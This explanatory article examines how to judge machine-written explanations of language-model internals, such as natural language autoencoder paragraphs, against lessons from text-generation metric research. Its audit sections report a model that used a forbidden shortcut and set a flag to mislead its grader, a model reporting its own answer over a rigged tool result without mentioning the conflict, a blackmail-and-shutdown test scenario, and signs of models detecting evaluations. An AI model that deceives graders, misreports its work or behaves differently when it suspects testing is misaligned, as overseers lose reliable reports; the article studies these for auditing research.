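# Evaluating free-text explanations of model internals: what the failures of text-generation evaluation teach

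## What free-text explanations of model internals are

A free-text explanation of model internals is a sentence or paragraph in ordinary language that describes what some internal part or state of a language model represents or does, such as "This neuron responds to days of the week." These explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network computes its outputs. People wrote the early ones by hand, but a large model has too many parts for that, so language models now write hundreds of thousands of explanations of other language models.

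Anthropic has used some of this text as safety evidence. In its 2026 pre-deployment audits of its models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, it read machine-written paragraphs about the models' internal states and drew conclusions about what the models suspected but didn't write down. How much to trust such a paragraph depends on what it describes, what wrote it, and what information the writer had.

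### Activations, neurons, heads and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of unlabeled numbers, called an activation, for each token position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this process as a running total. Each layer takes the current list, computes an update and adds it back in, so the activation at a given layer equals the token's starting representation plus all the updates up to that point. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

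Attention heads and feed-forward blocks, also called MLPs, write the updates. Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes weights over the tokens so far and brings in a weighted mixture of their information. Feed-forward blocks transform the information at a single position, and their intermediate values are the model's neurons. A neuron yields one number per token. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) uses the convention that a neuron fires when that number is positive.

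It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one concept. Many respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a person, possibly because the model packs more concepts into its activations than the activations have dimensions. This is why much of the field has moved from neurons to features. A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers treat as one unit of meaning, and the usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that re-expresses an activation *h* as a much longer list *z*, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

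z = f(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of *z* measures how strongly one feature is present, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs with about 262,000 features for a single layer.

Calling something a "feature" can overstate its role in the model. In their survey, Barez and colleagues reserve the word for structures that both predict a concept and causally affect the model's behaviour where that concept is involved. Researchers commonly use it for any direction an SAE returns, but Barez and colleagues warn that many of these directions may have no causal role.

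A circuit, finally, is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce some particular behaviour, such as comparing two numbers.

### Descriptions of neurons and features

The oldest kind of machine-written explanation is a short phrase describing one neuron or feature. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced the method that most later work adapts. GPT-4 was given passages on which a neuron in the older model GPT-2 fired strongly, along with the firing strengths. It then summarized what the passages had in common. OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons.

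A typical explanation of a neuron is "days of the week", one of the descriptions that *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked. The neuron fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class, as expected from the description, but did not fire on "Thursday" in a sentence about shopping.

The writer of such a description sees only text and how strongly the neuron fires on it, not how the firing affects the rest of the model. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. That description fits whether the neuron signals that the next word needs a capital letter or adds one to a count of sentences. Feldhus and Kopf point out that descriptions also change with the prompt and with the model that generates them.

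Meng and colleagues tried to describe features without using example passages. They add a feature's direction to the internal state of a language model while it reads a fixed prompt, and they fine-tune the model's later layers to produce a description. Only the direction changes from one feature to the next. However, the training answers came from Neuronpedia, an online collection whose descriptions were inferred from strongly activating passages. The model therefore learned what a good description looks like from descriptions based on example passages.

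### Roles in a circuit

Explaining a circuit means describing what each component does. The best-known example is the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers who first mapped this circuit called one of its attention heads (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) a "name mover head" because it attends to the recipient's name and copies it to the end of the sentence.

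Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave the same head to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, that is, a language model that chooses its own experiments and reads the results before choosing more. The agent could use three main tools:

- attention patterns, which show where the head looks;
- the logit lens, which translates an intermediate state into the words it would promote if the model stopped there;
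- activation patching, which swaps a component's output for its output on a different prompt and measures how the model's prediction changes.

The agent averaged about 14 tool calls per component across the study. It concluded that this head "identifies and promotes human names as recipients of actions". It added that the head does not respond to companies or planets, and that removing its contribution lowers the probability of the right name by 0.08 to 0.16.

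That is close to the expert account, but the experts described a copying operation, while the agent described a rule about people and social situations. The agent also wrote that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense" given how human interactions work, a claim none of its three tools could have tested. An explanation of this kind can mix measured results with commentary in the same confident tone.

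Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a similar agent with a stricter routine. It observes a component, proposes a role for it, and designs an intervention that could refute the proposal. If the intervention refutes the proposal, the agent starts again with a record of the refuted idea. They ran it on 84 small transformers that implement known programs, so each component's correct role is known in advance, as it is not for naturally trained models. In one of these transformers, which computes the running fraction of tokens that are "x", an MLP marks each "x" and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks.

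### Answers from activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain language. It is the most conversational of the four kinds because the user chooses the questions.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a version of the party game Taboo. Other researchers had fine-tuned models to give hints about a secret word without stating it. Karvonen and colleagues ran one of these models on a prompt that did not contain the word, collected its activations, and added them to the oracle's internal state at placeholder positions in a new prompt that asked about the secret word. In their illustration, the oracle answers "tree".

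The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study as it was before any fine-tuning to keep secrets, and it learns from about a million examples of three sorts. Some are questions about the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), such as what tone the assistant should take. Some are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the rest, the oracle must predict the tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it received. Researchers can look up the answers to all three. The secret word does not appear in the input, so finding it is well outside what the oracle was trained to do, and the oracle often fails. In the main Taboo test it got the word right 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

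A correct answer can also give a false impression of its source. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text, as anyone reading it could.

### Paragraphs from natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) explains a single activation in paragraphs of text, without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model, the verbalizer, receives the activation and writes about it. A second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone, and training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt version is close to the original. Unlike the training of oracles, this doesn't require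 known answers. The verbalizer first learns through supervised training to turn activations into summaries of the text so far, with summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 as targets. The finished explanations keep the format of those summaries, with short paragraphs that each have a topic heading.

In their introductory example, Claude Opus 4.6 is given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and completes the couplet with a line ending in "starving rabbit". The NLA's paragraph for the line break, before any of the second line is written, describes playful verse and repeatedly mentions a rabbit, with guesses at the ending such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model had already planned its rhyme.

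The same paragraph says the prompt contains the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it does not. This is confabulation, a fluent claim that is false or has no support. Anyone can catch this error by reading the prompt, but they can't check the rabbit claim that way because it is about the model's plans. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading NLA output for recurring themes and giving little weight to single details.

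### How these differ from a model's stated reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is output that the model produces token by token, like any other text, and a reader can follow it without access to the model's internals. A justification that the model writes after its answer is also output. Feldhus and Kopf note that such justifications tend to be more plausible (convincing to a reader) than other forms of explanation, but may not describe the computation that led to the answer.

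In the four kinds above, the text comes from a writer other than the model being explained: a person, a separate model, or a copy changed by further training. It describes an internal part or state, and it can contradict what the model wrote. Anthropic's public account of one such method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes a simulated test in which Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and learns something it could use to blackmail him. Claude declined to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But the NLA's text for the same transcript included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

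The verbalizer wrote that sentence, though the first person makes it easy to read as Claude's own. Anthropic's subtitle for the announcement, "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", encourages that misreading. The sentence may well describe something real in the model's state, but it is a second system's report and needs checking like any other.

### Use in audits

Outside the blackmail scenario, Anthropic also found signs in NLA text that the model knew it was being evaluated. These appeared on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. If a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will act in ordinary use. The accuracy of the NLA readings therefore directly affects how far the other safety tests can be trusted.

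Auditors also used NLAs to trace odd behaviour to its source. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA text from those transcripts repeatedly described the user's first language as something other than English, so the auditors looked for and found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. In the Mythos Preview audit, the model used a programming shortcut that its instructions forbade and then set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA text described an attempt to mislead the grader. The auditors could inspect training data to investigate the language problem, but no such data exists for checking a claim about what a model meant to do.

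Anthropic experimented with activation oracles and SAE features as well as NLAs in its alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, according to the system card, the safety document it published with the model.

### Natural language generation

Researchers in natural language generation (NLG) had been evaluating open-ended machine text for decades before free-text explanations of model internals appeared. They study how to produce readable text automatically, often from data that is not itself text. The Babytalk systems, for example, turned neonatal intensive care records into written summaries, with different versions for doctors, nurses and parents. An NLA also turns numbers into prose.

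*Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI* (Reiter, 2019) describes how NLG researchers approach such text. Every generated text has a communicative goal, such as helping someone make a decision, and evaluators ask whether the text is accurate and fluent and how well it serves that goal. The most direct test is to measure whether readers make better decisions. Evaluators most often use an easier method, which is to show people the text and ask them to rate it. Reiter asks whether such ratings give reliable estimates for explanations of AI systems, and whether someone should check the explanations for accuracy first.

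An NLA's paragraph is harder to check than a Babytalk summary, because a doctor can compare the summary with the patient's chart, while a reader of the paragraph has only a list of unlabelled numbers. Even with the easier problem, NLG research ran into three well-documented failures. Automatic metrics, the formulas that score a text without a human reader, correlated only weakly with human judgement. Human evaluations varied in what they asked raters to judge and in how far the raters agreed. Papers often reported too little about their evaluations for anyone else to check or repeat them.

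## What it can mean to call an explanation reasonable

Someone who calls an explanation of model internals reasonable could mean that it reads plausibly, is true of the model, agrees with the prompt, helped with a task, or is clearly written. NLG research had a similar problem because researchers asked raters to judge many different qualities, often under inconsistent names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that NLA explanations "read as plausible interpretations of model internals", which describes how the text reads, but an auditor wants to know whether it is true of the model.

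That makes five qualities, and each needs its own test:

| Quality | An explanation has it to the extent that | What would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plausibility | readers find it convincing, whether or not it is true of the model | asking readers |
| Source support | the text the model was processing bears out the explanation's claims about that text | comparing the two texts |
| Faithfulness | the role it gives to an internal state is the role that state plays in producing the model's behaviour | changing the state and watching the behaviour |
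| Usefulness | a person or program does some stated task better with it than without it | running the task both ways |
| Readability | its intended readers can understand it | checking what they understood |

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, asked researchers to distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. It learns to write what people find convincing, but nothing guarantees that its text matches the computation. The first stage of an NLA verbalizer's training, which uses summaries that Claude wrote, has the same weakness.

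The difference matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They think a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because relying on it has legal consequences. In their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

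They also argue that nobody should test faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is. A person who could tell by reading whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. But people can still judge the result of an experiment. Feldhus and Kopf cite work in which Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked people whether a feature's description agreed with its observed effect on the model's output.

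What counts as a model's "reasoning process" is hard to pin down, as Jacovi and Goldberg admit. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use a definition that fits internal states better: an explanation is faithful when the role it gives to a state is the role the state actually plays in producing the output. Their model case is an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had played no part in the answer, the swap should have changed nothing. (The features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the model, but the new answer came from the model itself.)

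Šekrst and Geld then divide explanations into parts that identify a state and parts that characterize it. Take the explanation that a state fires on "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this is the model deciding to soften bad news. The two words identify the state, and the rest characterizes it by giving it a purpose. Someone could swap in a different purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, and the words would still identify the same state. So a reader who confirms that the state fires on those words has learned nothing about its purpose.

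Faithfulness comes in degrees on both accounts. Any explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it leaves something out and will fail on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore ask for which tasks and inputs an explanation method is faithful enough to use. Šekrst and Geld would score an explanation by how many of its predictions about altered states come true. There is still no standard measure of faithfulness. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers use several proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

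### Useful, supported or readable, but not all three

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose explanations are useful but not faithful. The system highlights the words that supposedly led a model to its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more often and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached any answer.

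One of the better arguments for NLAs comes from an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They asked an auditing agent to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did, and the agent found the root cause more often when it had an NLA. This is good evidence that NLAs are useful for that task, and it would be surprising if the NLA text had no connection to the model's internals. But the result doesn't show that any particular sentence in the text was faithful.

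Conversely, a correct account of a large circuit could give its reader no insight. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical standards for the field, points to studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components.

An explanation can be readable and plausible but unsupported by the source text. Given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a reference to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". These are real annals of the Joseon dynasty and an obvious reference for such a text, but this one did not mention them.

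An explanation can become unreadable and still keep its information. In early experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs without first teaching the verbalizer to write summaries. In some of these runs, the text ended up garbled even as the reconstructor got better at rebuilding activations from it. The finished NLAs write clear English because the researchers added that first stage and a penalty for drifting from the style it taught, so the clarity is not evidence about the activation.

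These qualities can also change in opposite directions within one training run. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that as standard NLA training continues, explanations become more useful for predicting what the model will do but contain more unsupported details and writing defects. A single quality rating would average these changes together. Chen scores recoverable information, support from the context and writing quality separately, though none of these scores measures faithfulness.

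A careful rubric can leave out faithfulness on purpose. In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) present a rubric for explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions, such as which logical fallacy a passage contains. Its criteria include grammar, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, coherence and the plausibility of the evidence offered. The researchers left out faithfulness because it concerns the internal workings of AI models and they wanted a rubric for explanations in general. That was sensible for their purpose, but an explanation of a neuron could meet every criterion without anyone checking it against the neuron.

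### Three kinds of claim

How far an explanation can be checked depends on what it is about. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes truths about the input text, truths determined by the hidden state, and truths about the whole process that produces the output, including the model's plans or intentions.

One case from the Opus 4.6 audit contains all three. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the auditors had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA text from the transcript suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used that number instead of the tool's. The text also referred to deception at the token where the model misreported the result.

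- **The input text.** The transcript shows that the tool returned 492. Anyone can check this kind of claim by reading.
- **The hidden state.** The claim that the model already held 491 needs an experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, and found features for "ends with 91" active across the original problem.
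- **The process or intention.** The same graph showed the model drawing on both numbers in its final answer, but more strongly on the one it had computed itself. This supports the claim about where the answer came from. The graph can't show whether the model meant to deceive anyone.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the deception language as the model registering a discrepancy, because the language did not appear at earlier tokens, where a plan to deceive should have shown up. Their argument from timing is fair, but it relies on interpreting NLA text, not on an independent test of intention.

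Researchers can check claims about the input text in bulk and with little effort. They can check some claims about hidden states and mechanisms, but only indirectly and one at a time. They have no accepted test for claims about what a model believes or intends. Evidence for one kind of claim also doesn't establish another kind. As Denamganaï points out, an activation need not encode every detail of the text, so a statement that is true of the prompt can be false of the activation.

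### From "this makes sense" to "this is true of the model"

Readers rarely spell out the step from a sensible explanation to a true one. Written out, it needs something like the following premises:

1. The explanation reads as a sensible account of what the model is doing.
2. Readers can tell from the text whether an account fits the model.
3. The method would rarely produce a sensible account of something that isn't there.
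4. No conflicting account would fit the evidence equally well.

If all four hold, the explanation is probably true of the model.

Calling an explanation reasonable can mean that its account is sensible. NLA paragraphs often are, at least in their themes. But this is weak evidence that they describe the activation correctly when researchers trained the model that writes them to produce fluent summaries, because we would then expect a fluent summary whatever the activation holds.

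Jacovi and Goldberg's argument already counts against the premise that readers can tell true explanations from false ones, and psychology gives another reason for doubt. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces. On some trials, the researchers secretly swapped the photographs before asking for the reasons for the choice. Many participants didn't notice and explained why they had picked the face they had rejected. A later analysis found few systematic differences in language between these explanations and ordinary ones. The researchers knew which explanations were false only because they had recorded the original choices. The verbalizer doesn't work like a human mind, but its readers face the same problem and usually have no such record to check its explanations against.

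**The method rarely finds what isn't there.** The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found regions of its brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because the neuroscientists had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper uses "dead salmon" in a narrow sense, for a full analysis that returns an explanation even when run on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. In AI, that system is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper collects such results for feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction.

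It also reports a test on BERT, an older language model. For each layer, a probe (a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's activations) had to predict whether a film review was positive. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. The same kind of probe was then fitted to 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and the comparison used the p-value

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1),

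where B is the number of random networks. With B = 100 the smallest possible value is about 0.01. No layer of the trained model was significantly better than the random copies, though the later layers trended upward. Random layers still pass along information about the words they receive, and a probe can pick that up.

Some interpretability findings are not artefacts. In the same paper, BERT's middle layers revealed parts of speech better than random networks did, and the final layers of Pythia-160M did the same for the locations of places. Comparing a trained model with random networks separates what the model learned from what was already in its input.

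The paper's own tests use probes rather than free text, so they don't measure how often an NLA would write sensible paragraphs about a random network. Closer evidence comes from a study of feature descriptions that the paper cites, in which Heap and colleagues (2025) found apparently interpretable SAE features in randomly initialized transformers. Feldhus and Kopf report that a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the descriptions in that study. A sensible description of a feature is therefore not enough to show that the network learned the concept.

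**No conflicting account fits.** Even when a trained network has a real mechanism, several explanations can fit its behavior. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example. An input X, either 0 or 1, is copied to two nodes, A and B, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. "The output comes from A" and "the output comes from B" both predict every output correctly, but each leaves out half the mechanism. Finding this out requires an intervention. If an experimenter sets A to 1 when X is 0, the output becomes 1, but the account based on B alone predicts 0. Real networks have many more redundant paths, and researchers often don't know which intervention would distinguish the candidate explanations.

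Denamganaï tested how well one public NLA, trained on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, distinguishes between competing explanations. Another language model changed a single claim in each explanation, for example turning a user's question about trademark compliance into one about copyright. The NLA's own reconstructor then produced an activation from each version, and the version whose activation was closer to the real one won. The original won 60.2% of the comparisons across 35 conversations, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, so the result is consistent with chance. Against explanations of entirely different conversations, the original won all 320 comparisons. The sample is small, and Denamganaï had to assume that the original explanations were true. Still, the changed claims were about the input text and could be checked against the transcript alone, and the test could compare each version with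 the real activation, which a human auditor can't do.

If an explainer's checkable claims usually hold, it is reasonable to give its other claims some trust, provided both kinds fail at similar rates. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their measurements of confabulation cover only claims about the input text. Šekrst and Geld compare the verbalizer with a person who says that cilantro tastes like soap and that this is why they left the restaurant early. People are generally reliable about how things taste to them but much less reliable about the causes of their own behaviour, though they sound equally sure of both.

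### When plausibility is enough

The strongest reply is that all this is true, but a plausible explanation only has to suggest what to test next. Šekrst and Geld connect this to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it. A hypothesis can come from anywhere, provided someone then tests it properly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements.

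The reply describes much of actual practice. In the case of the English prompts answered in Russian, the auditors used the NLA text only as a reason to check the training data, where faulty examples confirmed its suggestion. A wrong suggestion would have wasted some of their time.

This approach doesn't work when there is no second step. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they can't observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so they changed conditions that ought to affect such a belief. They compared tests with real use, made test prompts more realistic, and pushed the model's internal state towards or away from awareness of testing. The NLA readings generally moved as predicted. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but argue that it could represent artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting and respond to these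 changes in the same way. They add that for hidden goals and strategic deception, the only known answers are the ones researchers plant in specially trained models.

They are right about the word "belief", but their objection may matter less for some audit decisions than they suggest. An auditor who wants to know whether good behaviour will carry over to real use can suppress the state and see whether the behaviour changes. That tests a consequence of the explanation without settling what the state represents. A claim that the model meant to mislead its grader is harder to defend this way, because the claim is entirely about intention.

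If auditors test only explanations they find plausible, they will tend to miss mechanisms that look strange to people, and later experiments can't correct for a hypothesis that nobody tried. Šekrst and Geld raise the related concern that a regulator who thinks NLAs reveal a model's true thoughts may treat the absence of an incriminating sentence as exoneration. They would accept untested characterizations in exploratory work, as long as researchers mark them as hypotheses and report the known error rate, but they want a characterization to pass an intervention test before it enters an audit record.

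## What NLG research found about automatic metrics

If readers can't tell a true explanation from a merely plausible one, an automatic score is a possible alternative to their ratings. NLG researchers adopted such scores mainly because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. They have since spent about two decades checking whether the scores measure what they were meant to measure.

### How BLEU scores a text

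The best-known metric is BLEU. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed it for machine translation, where developers needed a quick way to check the effect of daily changes to their systems. BLEU counts the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that a candidate text shares with one or more reference texts written by people, usually for n from 1 to 4.

For each n, the precision p_n is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Repetition doesn't help, because an n-gram earns credit only as many times as it occurs in a single reference. The candidate "the the the the the the the" therefore gets 2/7 against "The cat is on the mat", not 7/7. A two-word candidate could still score perfectly, so the formula includes a brevity penalty BP:

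BLEU = BP × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4), with BP = 1 if c > r and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r,

where c is the length of the candidate and r the length of the reference.

Suppose the reference is "This neuron responds to days of the week". A good paraphrase, "It fires on words like Monday and Thursday", shares no words with the reference and so scores 0. The description "This neuron responds to days of the month" is false, but it shares seven of eight words, six of seven pairs, five of six triples and four of five four-word runs. Its score is (7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5)^(1/4), or about 0.84.

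Papineni and colleagues acknowledged that a system that writes "East Asian economy" gets a much lower score if every reference has "economy of East Asia". They thought this was acceptable because BLEU only had to match human judgement on average over a test corpus, where these mismatches should affect all systems about equally.

### Testing whether a metric is valid

Metric validity is the degree to which a metric measures the quality it is meant to measure. To test it, researchers ask people to rate the texts or systems that the metric scored, then correlate the ratings with the scores. A correlation of 1 means the ratings and scores produce the same order, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they produce opposite orders.

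Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, compares metrics with the substitute measures used in medical research. For example, researchers may judge an AIDS drug by the amount of virus in patients' blood instead of waiting to see whether the patients live longer. This makes sense only if earlier studies showed that the amount of virus predicts survival. Reiter borrows thresholds from a German institute that assesses medical treatments, calling a correlation high if it is at least 0.85, medium if it is at least 0.70 but below 0.85, and low if it is below 0.70.

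In 34 papers reporting 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations, the correlations were mostly medium or high for whole translation systems. They were poor for single translations, and in NLG they were poor for both whole systems and single texts. Results also varied widely between very similar tests. For English-to-German news translation at WMT, an annual machine translation conference, the correlation was −0.43 in 2009 and 0.83 in 2013. A good result on one set of systems is therefore weak evidence that BLEU will work on the next set. Only one of the papers compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people did a task using the texts, and its correlations were all low or negative.

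### Ranking systems and judging single texts

Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017), in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, tested 21 metrics on 2,460 short texts about restaurants and hotels. Some metrics measured word overlap or similarity of meaning with a reference text, while others measured readability or grammar and needed no reference. Three systems generated the texts from three datasets, each turning a structured message, such as a hotel's name and the fact that it has internet access, into a sentence. Three crowdworkers rated each text on a six-point scale for informativeness, naturalness and overall quality.

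No metric correlated even moderately with people's ratings of individual texts. The highest correlation, 0.33, came from counting words per sentence, and only for one system on one dataset. The highest for a word-overlap metric was 0.30. The researchers also tested whether each metric could identify which of two texts for the same message people had rated higher, or whether the two texts had tied. The metrics were right 31% to 50% of the time, while random scores were right 25% to 45%.

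The crowdworkers agreed with one another only moderately, which limits how well any metric could match them. The metrics were also better at recognising bad texts than at telling good ones from average ones. Word-based metrics correlated with informativeness ratings at 0.3 to 0.5 among texts with low ratings, which made up no more than 7% of the data, but barely reached 0.2 among the rest. For example, one system wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", where the reference was "the donatello has internet". People gave it a 6, while the word-overlap metrics, rescaled to the same range, averaged 1.4.

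The metrics looked better at the system level, where the system with more word overlap also had the higher average rating for informativeness on all three datasets. Novikova and colleagues conclude that metrics are reliable for comparing systems, but their evidence is thin. Each dataset compared only two systems, so the metrics would have matched the ratings on all three by chance one time in eight. Reiter's review supports the conclusion better, though only for translation.

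A metric can easily be good at one of these jobs and bad at the other. In this invented example, three explainers each describe four neurons. People rate the accuracy of the descriptions from 1 to 6, and a metric scores them from 0 to 100.

| Explainer | Human ratings | Average | Metric scores for the same texts | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 3 | 30, 50, 30, 50 | 40 |
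| B | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 4 | 35, 55, 35, 55 | 45 |
| C | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 5 | 40, 60, 40, 60 | 50 |

The average metric scores put the explainers in the right order, and their correlation with the average human ratings is 1. The correlation is 0 within each explainer and 0.24 across all twelve texts. Explainer A's second description has a metric score of 50 and a human rating of 2, while explainer C's third scores only 40 on the metric but has a human rating of 6.

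Each metric score is 10 points above or below its explainer's average, for reasons unrelated to the ratings, and these deviations cancel in the averages. If such deviations are independent, the typical error of an average over n texts is proportional to 1/√n, so an error of 10 points on one text becomes half a point over 400 texts. Averaging doesn't remove the error that arises when a metric consistently gives higher scores to one explainer's style.

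NLG researchers could often accept a metric that was poor on single texts, because they wanted to know which system was better. Someone choosing between two explanation methods can often accept one for the same reason. But people use explanations of internals one at a time. The auditors who read that Claude Mythos Preview was trying to mislead its grader needed to know whether that passage was right about that transcript, which a good average score for the NLA wouldn't establish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for recurring themes, which averages over several passages. This helps less if the verbalizer makes the same mistake at neighbouring tokens, which seems likely when the activations come from the same text.

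### Metrics applied to explanations

*A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021) tested 11 metrics on explanations, which might have been an easier case than restaurant descriptions. To build their dataset, ExBAN, the researchers showed 85 people three Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how some events affect the probability of others, and asked them to explain each one in words. A separate group rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. The researchers used top-rated explanations as the references for the metrics.

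BLEU with runs of up to four words had a correlation of only 0.13 with informativeness. Two newer metrics did better. BERTScore, which compares words by the vectors a language model gives them in context, reached 0.37, and BLEURT, which uses a language model trained to score text, reached 0.39. The explanation "The alarm is triggered by a burglary or an earthquake" received top ratings for both qualities but a four-word BLEU score of zero. Its single-word BLEU score was 0.19, lower than the 0.28 for "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??", which raters thought was poor.

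These correlations may be inflated, because Clinciu and colleagues first dropped the explanations on which raters were split. The raters could also look at the diagram, and the metrics were computed against good reference explanations. Activations come with no such diagram or reference explanations.

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, studied systems that answer questions from Wikipedia articles and explain each answer by selecting the sentences that support it. The public HotpotQA leaderboard ranks these systems by joint-F1, which combines overlap with the correct answer and overlap with the sentences that human annotators chose. Schuff and colleagues asked 75 crowdworkers to judge ten systems from the leaderboard and five artificial ones, some of which gave random answers or random sentences.

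Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human measures were below 0.5. The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that rise and fall together. The automatic scores for answers were grouped with people's ratings of whether the answer was correct. Joint-F1 did not share a group with any human rating. The researchers also cite a study in which Kayser and colleagues (2021) tried ten metrics on free-text explanations of answers about images. The metrics did no better on these, and the best correlation was 0.29.

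Schuff and colleagues assume that the explanations are faithful and measure only qualities that readers can perceive. So even a metric that matched their ratings perfectly would be valid only for those qualities. To validate a metric for faithfulness, researchers would need to compare its scores with intervention results or use models with known mechanisms, such as the small transformers Khan and colleagues studied.

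### When the metric becomes the target

A valid metric can also stop being valid once people optimise it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. A simple model shows why. Let a system's score be its true quality plus an unrelated error, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e across systems. The correlation between score and quality is then

σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²).

If the systems' quality and the metric's error have equal spreads, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71. Suppose every competitor makes the same improvements, so that the systems differ only half as much in quality. The correlation falls to 0.45, even though nobody has gamed the metric. Optimising for the metric can lower it further, because developers keep any change that raises the score, including changes that raise only the error.

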